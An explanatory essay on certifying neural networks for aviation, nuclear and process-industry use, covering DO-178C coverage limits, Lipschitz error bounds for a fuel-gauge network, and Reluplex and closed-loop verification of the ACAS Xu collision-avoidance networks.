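# Certifying neural networks in aviation, nuclear power and process industry, and what carries over to general-purpose AI

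## What certification demands and why neural networks did not fit

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from fitting numbers to examples. Since the 1990s engineers have tried to get neural networks approved for aircraft, nuclear plants, and chemical and power plants, where an authority or a formal standard governs which equipment may do a safety-related job. Certification is a public authority's formal finding that a product meets safety or performance rules. To obtain it, the applicant presents an assurance argument, a chain of reasoning from evidence (tests, proofs, records of how people built the product) to the claim that the system is acceptably safe or accurate. The form of this argument was largely settled for ordinary software by the early 1990s, but neural networks did not fit it, and engineers have been looking for other arguments ever since. General-purpose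 AI, meaning large language models and other systems that perform many tasks nobody specified in advance, now raises the same problem.

### Who approves what

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets minimum standards for the design and performance of civil aircraft, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same in Europe. Many of their rules are broad. One requires a manufacturer to show that equipment performs its intended function under all foreseeable operating conditions, but does not specify how to show this. The manufacturer and the authority then agree on a "means of compliance", usually one that the authority has already recognised in published guidance. A manufacturer may propose another, but must persuade the authority that it is good enough.

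In nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and operators apply for an amendment to change anything the licence fixes. Vendors can also ask NRC staff to review a method once, in a generic report that many plants can then cite. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) puts more of the burden on the operator, who writes a safety case for ONR's inspectors to assess. A safety case is a structured, documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

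The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires many power plants and factories to monitor their stack emissions, and it decides whether a plant may calculate an emission with a model instead of measuring it with an instrument. Its concern is narrower, mainly the model's accuracy, because an error produces a false pollution record.

In chemical and other process plants, often no agency approves each controller. Companies rely on standards, above all IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as shutting off the feed to a vessel when the pressure gets too high. An assessor with some independence from the project checks the work against the standard.

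### From one in a billion to a grade for software

Aviation safety analysis starts from how a failure would affect the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on large airplanes, sorts "failure conditions" into five classes and ties the tolerable frequency of each to its severity. The last column of the table below gives the usual design assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that sets how much development evidence an item needs.

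| Failure condition | Typical effect | Tolerable average frequency per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
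| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | A |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the billion with a rough calculation. It starts from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all systems together, and assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Each condition therefore gets a hundredth of the allowance, or 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 100 is more a convention than a count, and the FAA treats the resulting figures as guidelines that support its engineers' judgement. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

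Hardware engineers can meet these demands with backup parts and measured failure rates, but design errors are harder to handle. A programming mistake is in every copy of a program from the start, so three identical computers can all make it at once, and nobody has a measured rate to put into the calculation. Meeting the demands by testing alone would take billions of failure-free hours. According to the FAA's circular, engineers used to find design errors by exhaustive testing, but for complex systems such testing is either impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run. The agency therefore accepts "development assurance" for these systems, a disciplined and documented process that gets stricter as the possible harm grows.

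A manufacturer of DAL A software shows that people built and checked it with great care. This evidence substitutes for a measured failure rate of one in a billion, and most of the trouble with neural networks follows from that substitution. If a technology does not allow the usual kind of care, the manufacturer has no other evidence to fall back on.

Industrial safety has a parallel scale in IEC 61508, which gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A function that acts only on demand, like the pressure trip, may fail dangerously on fewer than one demand in ten at SIL 1, and each further level tightens the limit tenfold, to fewer than one in ten thousand at SIL 4. For functions that work continuously, SIL 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure per hundred million hours. The standard has the same gap for software as aviation does, and its committee filled it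 similarly, with tables that grade development techniques from "highly recommended" to "not recommended" at each level.

### How developers show that ordinary software is fit to fly

DO-178C is the recognised process for airborne software. The US standards body RTCA published it in 2011 to succeed DO-178B of 1992. DO-178C contains 71 objectives for DAL A software and 26 for DAL D.

The work begins with high-level requirements, such as that a warning light comes on when the fuel in a tank falls below 200 kilograms. Developers break these down into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. At the stricter levels, they also record the links between requirements and code in both directions. A reviewer can follow the links forward to check that every requirement has code behind it, and backward to find the requirement behind any piece of code. Code that traces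 back to no requirement may be an unintended function.

Developers also write tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, stress that this measurement is a check on the tests, not a test itself. Code not linked to a requirement may never run during requirements-based testing, so code that did not run points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

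How finely developers measure test coverage depends on the DAL. Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, lists the requirements in its *DO-178C Guidance*. Level D requires tests for all requirements, level C requires tests that run every statement, and level B requires tests that take every decision both ways. Level A requires "modified condition/decision coverage" (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. The weaker measures miss many errors. Hayhurst and colleagues give an example with two lines of code, one of which should act if x is greater than 1 *and* y equals 0. A single test with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4 runs every statement, but it would still pass if the programmer had typed *or* instead of *and*.

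MC/DC is a compromise, because testing every combination of n inputs to a decision takes 2ⁿ tests, while MC/DC generally needs a minimum of n + 1. Hayhurst and colleagues report decisions with 36 or more conditions in real level A avionics. At a hundred tests a second, testing all combinations of 36 separate inputs would take almost 22 years, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

Even for ordinary software, DO-178C justifies only implicitly its assumption that software developed to it deserves the intended confidence. NASA researchers therefore reconstructed the standard's assurance argument in a report for the FAA. The lack of an explicit argument did little harm while programs resembled those the standard's committee had in mind. It matters more when an applicant cannot meet an objective as written and wants to know its purpose.

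### A network small enough to work by hand

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a research report for the FAA, describes the neuron, the basic unit of a network, as a weighted sum followed by an activation function. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, usually with a constant called a bias. The activation function then transforms the sum nonlinearly. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a feedforward network, signals travel only from the inputs, through one or more hidden layers, to the output, so the output depends only on the current inputs.

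Take two temperature probes, with readings x₁ and x₂ scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a requirement that the output y equal the higher reading. Two hidden neurons are enough:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(0.8x₂ + 0.1)

y = 0.5h₁ + 1.25h₂ − 0.125

If the probes read 0.7 and 0.4, the first neuron gives 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6 and the second gives 0.32 + 0.1 = 0.42. The output is 0.3 + 0.525 − 0.125 = 0.7, which is correct.

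Training normally sets the weights, using examples that each pair some inputs with the desired output. Suppose the weight 0.5 in the last line had started out as 0.3. The same readings would then give 0.58, which is 0.12 too low. A simple training rule multiplies this shortfall by the signal that the weight acted on (0.6) and by a step size, say 0.5, and adds the result to the weight: 0.3 + 0.12 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.336. The output rises to about 0.60. A procedure called backpropagation calculates the corresponding corrections for weights in earlier layers, and the computer repeats the process over many examples until the error is small. Training may settle on a mediocre solution that no small step improves, which Wilkinson and colleagues list as a common concern.

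After training a network, developers check it on test data, which are examples they held back. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes test data from validation data, which developers use to tune the network before the final test.

### Where each demand breaks

A reviewer cannot trace the weight 0.8 to a specific part of the requirement, because "the higher reading" is a property of all the numbers together and no single number implements part of it. The requirement also does not determine the numbers. Doubling the first neuron's incoming weights to 4 and −4 and halving its outgoing weight to 0.25 leaves the network's output unchanged for every possible input. There are infinitely many such variants, and a reviewer has no grounds for preferring one.

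A patient engineer could work out what this toy network does by reading it backward, but that is not possible for networks with thousands or millions of weights. In *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), which runs joint research for the industry, specialists from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and other organisations listed this problem among eight obstacles to certification. They wrote that anyone can extract the weights and connections, but that this information does not describe the intended behaviour, and that tracing from the network back to a requirement may be impossible. Wilkinson and colleagues reached much the same view four years earlier. Inspection often cannot establish the link, so the only option left is to show by testing that the network behaves as specified.

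Testing is also a problem, because the coverage measures no longer show how thoroughly the software has been tested. Written as a program, the toy network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and makes one decision, which sets the sum to zero if it is negative. With inputs of 0.3 and 0.6, the first neuron's sum is −0.6 and becomes zero, the second's is 0.58 and stays, and the output is 0.6, as it should be. That one test runs every statement and takes the decision both ways. Because the decision contains a single condition, the test also achieves MC/DC, the coverage measure for software on which everyone's life depends. If the first weight were mistakenly stored as 3 instead of 2, the test would still pass, but readings of 0.7 and 0.4 would give the wrong output, 1.05.

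Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. Coverage tools can count the branches that hold much of the complexity in conventional code, but a network's complexity is in its parameters. AVSI notes that engineers can often remove more than 90% of a trained network with minimal effect on its performance, and compares this to deleting dead code. Coverage analysis would not have identified any of the removable parts, because they all run on every input.

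Neural networks also change the form that requirements take. An engineer can write the rule for the two probes in one line, so that task does not need a network. Engineers use networks when the rule is hard to write down, as in recognising a runway in a camera image, and the training examples then form part of the specification. Wilkinson and colleagues consider this both a strength and a weakness, because developers do not need to understand the underlying process in detail, but the training data must therefore contain all of the intended behaviour. Reviewers must now check whether the dataset is complete and correct, as they previously did for written requirements. AVSI doubted that anyone could assemble extensive data for the endless variety of routine and emergency conditions in flight, and added that if the data comes from a simulator, someone must qualify the simulator as well.

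The toy example shows how a gap in the data can hide a fault. If both probes read colder than the scale allows, at −0.4 and −0.5, the network should give the higher reading, −0.4, but it gives −0.025. It works perfectly between 0 and 1, so no example from that range would have revealed the fault. This is why almost every proposal for certifying a network declares an operating envelope, the range of inputs and conditions within which people may rely on it. (Agogino and colleagues call this the "operational design domain".) A network can still fail inside the envelope, because it has been trained on only a finite number of points there. AVSI warned that slight changes to an input can produce wrong answers, and that methods for finding such inputs were well ahead of methods for proving that none exist. Trained networks also tend to make some errors even on their test data, so a safety analyst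 has to plan for occasional wrong outputs from a network that is working as designed.

In April 2021 a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (AIR6988), which compares existing aerospace standards with the way people develop machine learning. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the committee worried about insufficient training data, unintended behaviour that conventional checks do not catch, and outputs that neither designers nor users can explain. It was also concerned that the measures used to describe a network are probabilities, while the systems around it require definite behaviour. The committee concluded that the traditional methods were not sufficient on their own. This conclusion leaves much of the existing process in place, and the committee went on to draft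 a standard to supplement it.

### Fixed networks and networks that keep learning

Everything so far concerns fixed networks, whose weights do not change in service. The network that engineers tested is therefore the one that flies. For that reason, Wilkinson and colleagues judged that a fixed network raises much the same in-service concerns as a conventional algorithm, provided that engineers have thoroughly reviewed its nonlinear behaviour. Agogino and colleagues point out that a developer can gather data in service, retrain the network on the ground and install a replacement. The replacement is a new fixed network and needs its own evidence.

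Online learning, in which the weights change while the system is in service, is even harder to certify. A controller that learns this way could in principle keep an aircraft flyable after damage its designers had not foreseen. But the weights can take infinitely many values, so no set of tests covers them. Wilkinson and colleagues add that testers may not know what output to expect, because it depends on a learning history they cannot observe. They checked one such controller against the objectives of DO-178B and DO-178C and concluded that software assurance alone could not make it safe. Designers would first have to impose limits on the whole system, for instance on how far each learned value may move. In 2016 they could cite decades of research on adaptive control and several military applications, but none in a commercial aircraft.

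The authorities make the same distinction. AVSI's project expected the first uses in commercial aviation to be fixed networks, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA now separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI and will begin with the learned kind.

### Five kinds of outcome

Engineers' accounts of this history often call a network "certified" or "certifiable" when something weaker happened. Five outcomes need separate names:

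- Approved: an authority has formally found that the product meets its rules.
- Approved with conditions: the finding holds only within stated limits, such as a narrow operating envelope or a required fallback (the conventional system or conservative value that takes over when the network is disengaged or outside its envelope).
- Cleared for research flight: the responsible body has let a particular aircraft fly with the network aboard as an experiment. This gives no permission for commercial service.
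- Guidance or research only: people have published a method, a demonstration or a set of expectations, and no authority has ruled on a product.
- Never applied for: nobody put the system before an authority at all.

A recent case shows how easily guidance can be mistaken for certification. Collins Aerospace built a compact network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, a DAL D function because the pilot always decides. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the company and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an approved "issue paper". They conclude that such algorithms can be certified. But the FAA approved a way of showing compliance, which is separate from finding that the finished product complies. Until the FAA makes that finding, the case counts as guidance.

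The list includes no outright refusals because published ones are hard to find. Applicants talk to the authority early, and the FAA's circular advises them to seek agreement on their means of compliance at the start, so a project with no chance of approval can end after a meeting, without a recorded decision. The standards also lacked guidance on machine learning for a long time. AVSI observed in 2020 that DO-178C still had none, so manufacturers had to find out at their own expense whether machine learning would be accepted. EASA has since been more explicit, and it currently accepts no machine-learning items at DAL A or B.

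In industry, the closest thing to a refusal is an entry in IEC 61508, where a table of software techniques marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upward. The entry concerns the use of AI to anticipate and correct faults and does not name neural networks, but engineers have often read it as a warning against machine learning in general. A developer may still use the technique after giving reasons and getting the assessor's agreement. Companies also kept using networks in jobs the standard does not cover, and a review for Britain's Health and Safety Executive already covered industrial uses in 2001. The absence of a network from a cockpit or a shutdown system is therefore weak evidence of what an authority would have decided, since in many cases no one asked for a decision.

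## Proving error bounds on a fixed network: fuel gauges and collision avoidance

A fixed network is a mathematical function, so the same inputs always produce the same output. Mathematicians can often bound a function over a range of inputs without evaluating it at every point. Around 2000, engineers at the aerospace supplier Goodrich began to do this for a network meant for an aircraft fuel gauge. This was an early case of formal verification, which means proving that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. Such a proof would make up for the failure of coverage measures, because it would not depend on whether tests had reached every part of the network. Its value to an authority depends on which property the engineers proved and over which inputs.

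### A network in place of a table

A fuel gauge turns sensor signals into a quantity of fuel. Tanks have awkward shapes and the sensors respond nonlinearly, so engineers cannot write down a formula. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, engineers usually build a detailed computer model of the tank, run it for many combinations of conditions and store the results in a lookup table. In flight, the software finds the nearest entries and interpolates between them. Such tables need a lot of memory because every input adds a dimension. Five inputs with 20 values each make 20⁵ = 3.2 million entries. A table also treats each sensor as independent, although the readings are linked and a method that used those links could be more accurate.

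Goodrich and a research company, Barron Associates, trained a feedforward network on data from the same kind of tank model, checked it against separate data during training, and then fixed the weights. A network with n inputs, one output and a single hidden layer of p neurons has np + 2p + 1 parameters, so one with five inputs and 20 hidden neurons has only 141 numbers to store.

In *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent granted in 2002, Zakrzewski, who worked at Goodrich, argues that such a network can be certified. Zakrzewski thought neural networks were considered unpredictable because people confused training with use. Training can be unpredictable, but a trained network is deterministic, and a reviewer can examine it without knowing how it was trained. A lookup table and a network are both ways of storing a function, so an authority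 that can certify the table should also be able to certify the network, provided the applicant shows that the two agree closely enough everywhere.

This argument avoids the difficulty of tracing weights to requirements. The network's only requirement is to match the table, and engineers can check that without interpreting the weights.

### Bounding the error between test points

The remaining difficulty is the word "everywhere", since a test covers only one point. Zakrzewski's solution uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit K on how steeply a function can rise or fall. For any two inputs v and z,

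|f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K · ‖v − z‖

where ‖v − z‖ is the distance between the inputs. For a network with one hidden layer, an engineer can calculate a valid K directly from the weights:

K = s · Σₖ |wₖ| · √(Σᵢ wₖᵢ²)

Here wₖᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden neuron k, wₖ is that neuron's outgoing weight, and s is the steepest slope of the activation function. For a ReLU, s = 1, so the two-probe network from the previous section has K = 0.5 × √(2² + 2²) + 1.25 × 0.8 ≈ 2.41. The formula gives a safe but pessimistic limit. The true limit is 1 within that network's envelope, because its output equals the higher reading and cannot change faster than the readings do.

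Imagine a simplified gauge with one input, a fuel height between 0 and 100 cm, and a specification that lets the network differ from the table by at most 10 kg. The table's output never changes by more than 12 kg per centimetre and the network's never by more than 14, so the error (the difference between them) cannot change by more than 26 kg per centimetre. An engineer tests every whole centimetre and finds an error of +3 kg at 40 cm and +5 kg at 41 cm. Moving away from either point, the error can grow by at most 26 kg per centimetre. The two limits meet near the middle of the interval, where the error can be at most

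(3 + 5) ÷ 2 + 26 × 1 ÷ 2 = 17 kg

and at least 4 − 13 = −9 kg. The upper figure breaks the 10 kg limit even though both measured errors were small. The network may still be fine, but the tests are too far apart to show it. If the engineer tests every quarter of a centimetre, the second term shrinks from 13 kg to 3.25 kg. If none of the measured errors exceeds 5 kg in either direction, no error anywhere between 0 and 100 cm can exceed 8.25 kg. That takes 401 tests, and the conclusion holds for infinitely many inputs.

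*Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) describes this basic procedure, which tests the network on a uniform grid and then bounds the error using the growth rates of both functions. The patent adds two refinements. The first also uses the slope of the error at each test point, so only the change in slope has to be bounded. The second calculates constants separately for each grid cell. These are tighter than a single constant for the whole range because few neurons are at their steepest in any one small cell.

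The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid of 401 points along each of five axes has about ten trillion points. *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks* (Zakrzewski, 2004) acknowledges that this growth restricts the method to problems with few dimensions, and proposes random tests instead. The number of random tests needed does not depend on the number of inputs, but the tests provide an estimate of the probability of failure rather than a guarantee.

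The sensors in a realistic gauge are noisy and overlap. They may measure pressure, temperature, acceleration and the travel time of an ultrasonic pulse, and most combinations of these readings never occur. Zakrzewski therefore lays the grid over the possible states of the tank, described by variables such as its two tilt angles and the height of the fuel. For each state, the tank model gives the true quantity of fuel and the readings the sensors would produce, and the engineer feeds those readings to the network. Sensor noise can add at most K times its own size to the error.

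All of these bounds are relative to the tank model, so if the model is wrong, the network will be wrong by a similar amount. A static model, for example, does not include how fuel sloshes in flight or how some sensors lag behind it. Zakrzewski accepts that an authority may want to certify the model together with the physical sensors. With the proof, the main thing left to justify is the model. That is still progress, because the conventional table also depends on a model and the industry already accepts such tables.

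### Was the gauge ever approved?

Barron Associates and Goodrich turned the method into software. Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, extended the method to networks built from polynomials and reported that a tool based on it was "in the process of being qualified by the FAA". Qualification lets developers rely on a tool's output in place of a check they would otherwise have to do themselves, but it would not have approved any gauge.

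No public record shows that the FAA finished qualifying the tool or that any authority approved the gauge. In 2004 Zakrzewski was still discussing whether authorities might accept statistical verification, and Wilkinson and colleagues treated the gauge as research in their 2016 report for the FAA. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation by Cofer (2023), included fuel measurement in a chart of possible aviation uses, among the simple ones where progress could come first. On this evidence, the gauge remained a research project, and later accounts that cite it as a precedent for certification overstate what it achieved.

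### Collision avoidance as a very large table

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a collision avoidance system developed in response to midair collisions. Its successor, ACAS X, treats an encounter between two aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty, with a large penalty for a near collision and a smaller one for an unnecessary alert. A computer works backward from the end of the encounter to calculate the expected penalty of every possible advisory in every situation, and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

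The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises on turns. Its seven inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It can issue "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary, or advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

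The evidence for this logic came from simulation. Engineers ran 1.5 million encounters, drawn from a statistical model of how aircraft fly, and compared the number of near midair collisions with and without the system. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes these simulations as part of the earlier approach to certification. The simulations measure average risk and do not show whether the system is safe in every encounter. No system could be, because a faster intruder can always cause a collision if it is trying to.

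The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a problem for certified avionics hardware, so its developers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce its scores. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 weights, and together they need less than 3 megabytes. The developers also simulated 1.5 million encounters using the networks and found a near-collision probability of about 1 in 10,000, allowing for sensor noise.

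The collision avoidance network, like the fuel gauge network, replaces a table to save memory, but small errors matter more in it. A gauge reading that is off by 5 kg is still nearly right, whereas the collision avoidance system acts on whichever of five scores is lowest. When "strong left" and "strong right" score almost the same, a tiny error in one score can reverse the turn. A bound on the error of the scores is therefore not enough, so researchers looked for ways to prove statements about the advisory itself.

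### How Reluplex splits cases

Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, proves such statements by searching for an exception. To prove that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, Reluplex searches for an input with an intruder straight ahead and "clear of conflict" as the lowest score. Any such input is a counterexample, and if Reluplex establishes that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region.

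The search would be easy if networks were linear, because the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, efficiently solves systems of linear equations and inequalities. ReLUs make the network nonlinear, but each has only two states, active when its sum is positive and inactive when it is negative. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the whole network is linear.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the two-probe network's output, y, is never lower than the first reading, x₁, when both readings are between 0 and 1. The program searches that range for readings that give y < x₁.

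1. The second neuron's sum is 0.8x₂ + 0.1, which always lies between 0.1 and 0.9. This neuron is active throughout and needs no split.
2. The first neuron's sum is 2x₁ − 2x₂, which can have either sign, so the program has to consider both cases.
3. If the first neuron is active, the output works out as y = x₁, which contradicts y < x₁.
4. If it is inactive, then x₁ ≤ x₂ and the output is y = x₂, which is at least x₁. This is also a contradiction.

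No exception exists, so the property holds for all inputs in the range. Two neurons could have required four cases, but calculating bounds first reduced these to two. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, so avoiding splits becomes essential. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no algorithm can solve every case quickly.

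Reluplex postpones splitting for as long as it can. It represents each neuron by two variables, its input sum and its output, and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent while it searches for a solution. It repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. Meanwhile it keeps tightening the bounds. After it had split about 10% of the neurons, the bounds often determined the state of all the others. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems in at most 93 seconds each. The best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

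Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, the score of "clear" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. For the same intruder, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. An intruder close ahead and approaching never produces "clear" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
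| 4. A slower intruder close ahead and flying away never produces "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
| 5. A near intruder approaching from the left produces "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. A sufficiently distant intruder produces "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time | – |
| 8. With large vertical separation, "weak left" is followed only by "weak left" or "clear" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
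| 9. A nearby intruder produces "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. A far-away intruder produces "clear" after a strong left turn | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

The two failures had different causes. For property 8, Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the table, confirming a discrepancy that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 was false for nearly every network that Katz and colleagues checked, but they later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may keep advising it when the intruder is far away. The property was wrong because the engineers had written it without allowing for this bias. Finding such mistakes is a benefit of the method, but this one also shows that engineers can get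 even a short list of properties wrong.

Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could alter the advisory. Around one of the five arbitrary points they tested, changes of up to 0.05 could alter it, but none of up to 0.025 could. They could prove stability for all inputs only on small networks. Because Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, its results are not proofs in the strictest sense, despite safeguards against accumulating errors. Katz and colleagues left strict proofs to future work.

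### Collisions that the ten properties missed

Each property in the table concerns a single answer from a network. But a collision develops over many seconds, and the network gives a new answer every second as the aircraft turns and its position relative to other aircraft changes. Engineers call a check of single answers "open-loop" and a check of this whole cycle "closed-loop". Avoiding collisions, the aim of the system, is a closed-loop property.

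Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that no collision can happen. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one, whatever the network's size or design. They then worked backward from collisions, defined as situations in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other with no vertical separation. They divided these situations into 1,267,200 small sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, kept only the positions where the network would have issued the advisory that leads to that set, and repeated the step. If every path backward ends because no such positions remain, no collision can happen. If a path reaches back to a distance of more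 than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, then a normal start can lead to a collision.

Their assumptions favoured the networks. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory instantly and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. Even so, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the same collisions occurred when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one case, the network issued a turn advisory as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In a more troubling case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the path of an intruder coming up from behind, and the network's advisories turned it back into that path. A system can reduce total collisions in simulation and still cause some that would not have happened without it, and comparing totals does not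 reveal those collisions.

In a third case, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, so the angle to it, one of the network's inputs, jumped from −180 to +180 degrees even though the physical situation had hardly changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

None of this contradicts the earlier proofs. Property 3, which concerns an intruder approaching from close ahead, covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, directions within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and aircraft speeds of at least 980 feet per second. The system operates at distances up to 60,760 feet and speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second. Many of the collisions that Bak and Tran found involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, well outside the range that proof covers.

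Bak and Tran proved safety for a narrower operating envelope. With the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which is faster than airliners cruise, the rounded system was safe in all 3.7 million cases. The proof took about 32 minutes and applies only to the system with rounding, so an operator relying on it would have to install the rounding step too. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, the search found a collision in the original system.

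They also tested how well random simulation would have done. In 1.5 million random encounters at equal altitude, an average of 17 ended in a collision. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. Even 150 million simulations with different starting altitudes found no collision with the aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, although the backward search had found the one at 964. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the original evaluation used realistic encounters to estimate how often collisions would happen in practice, while uniformly random encounters include many that are very unlikely. But the 1.5 million simulations could not establish that the networks had no such faults.

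Bak and Tran searched only the networks, so it is unclear how many of the faults came from the table. The slow aircraft that turned too late might also have done so with the table, since the likely remedy is a longer range. Any argument from equivalence has this weakness, because a network that matches its table perfectly also has the table's mistakes.

An Airbus design that Damour and colleagues published in 2021 instead keeps the table as a backup for the network. An authority then has to accept the network only where it can replace the table, and the conventional system covers the rest. But whatever remains of the table takes up memory that the network was supposed to save.

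### What verifiers can handle now

In 2023, Liu, Cofer and Osipychev applied Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to a Boeing collision avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for good outcomes. According to Cofer, the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction and dangerously close, under 2,750 metres away, as the engineers expected, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. This network had no table to match, so the engineers found the fault only because they had thought to check that situation. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* reports that another verifier, Venus, likewise produced either conditions for safe operation or counterexamples when applied to two Boeing systems.

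In Europe, EASA and Collins Aerospace studied how such proofs could support certification. Their project, Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), which reported in April 2023, matched verification techniques to the objectives in EASA's machine learning guidance and tried them on a network that estimates a component's remaining useful life. The team checked the network's stability, robustness and monotonicity (more wear, for example, should never lengthen the estimated life), and assessed how far the tools could scale. Collins wanted EASA to recognise formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for key objectives. ForMuLA was research to support guidance, and no product received approval through it.

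Network size remains the main limit. Ducoffe (2024), in a presentation for the Toulouse AI institute ANITI, noted that exact methods such as Marabou converge to the true answer but do not scale to larger networks. Faster tools replace each ReLU with simple upper and lower limits, so they sometimes fail to prove a property that is true. The best of them can handle image networks much larger than those of ACAS Xu, but usually for a modest property, such as that slight changes to one particular image do not change the network's answer. Developers are also extending the exact methods. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing, and still cites the ACAS Xu networks as evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

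Networks that take images as input are hard to verify for reasons beyond their number of neurons. Bak and Tran's method works for a network of any size, but only if it has few inputs, because the computer has to go through the combinations. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images. No one can write "this image contains a runway" as a set of inequalities on pixels either, so a more powerful verifier would still have no property to prove. *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, a conference talk, calls formal verification a promising means of compliance but says that describing the operating envelope accurately is a central challenge.

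### When the list of properties is incomplete

A certification authority wants to know that a network does what it should and nothing harmful. A proof shows that the network does what it should for the properties being proved, but it helps rule out harmful behavior only as far as those properties cover everything that matters. The ACAS Xu networks met most of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked, yet they could still steer an aircraft into a collision.

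There are two ways to narrow this gap. For the fuel gauge, engineers could replace the list with one property, agreement with a table over the whole range, which rules out unintended behaviour beyond the permitted error. For collision avoidance, Bak and Tran searched directly for any path to a collision, which the system is meant to prevent. The first approach depends on a model of the tank and the second on a model of the aircraft's motion, and neither proof covers anything its model omits. But engineers can examine a physical model and compare it with measurements, which is much easier than interpreting 13,000 weights.

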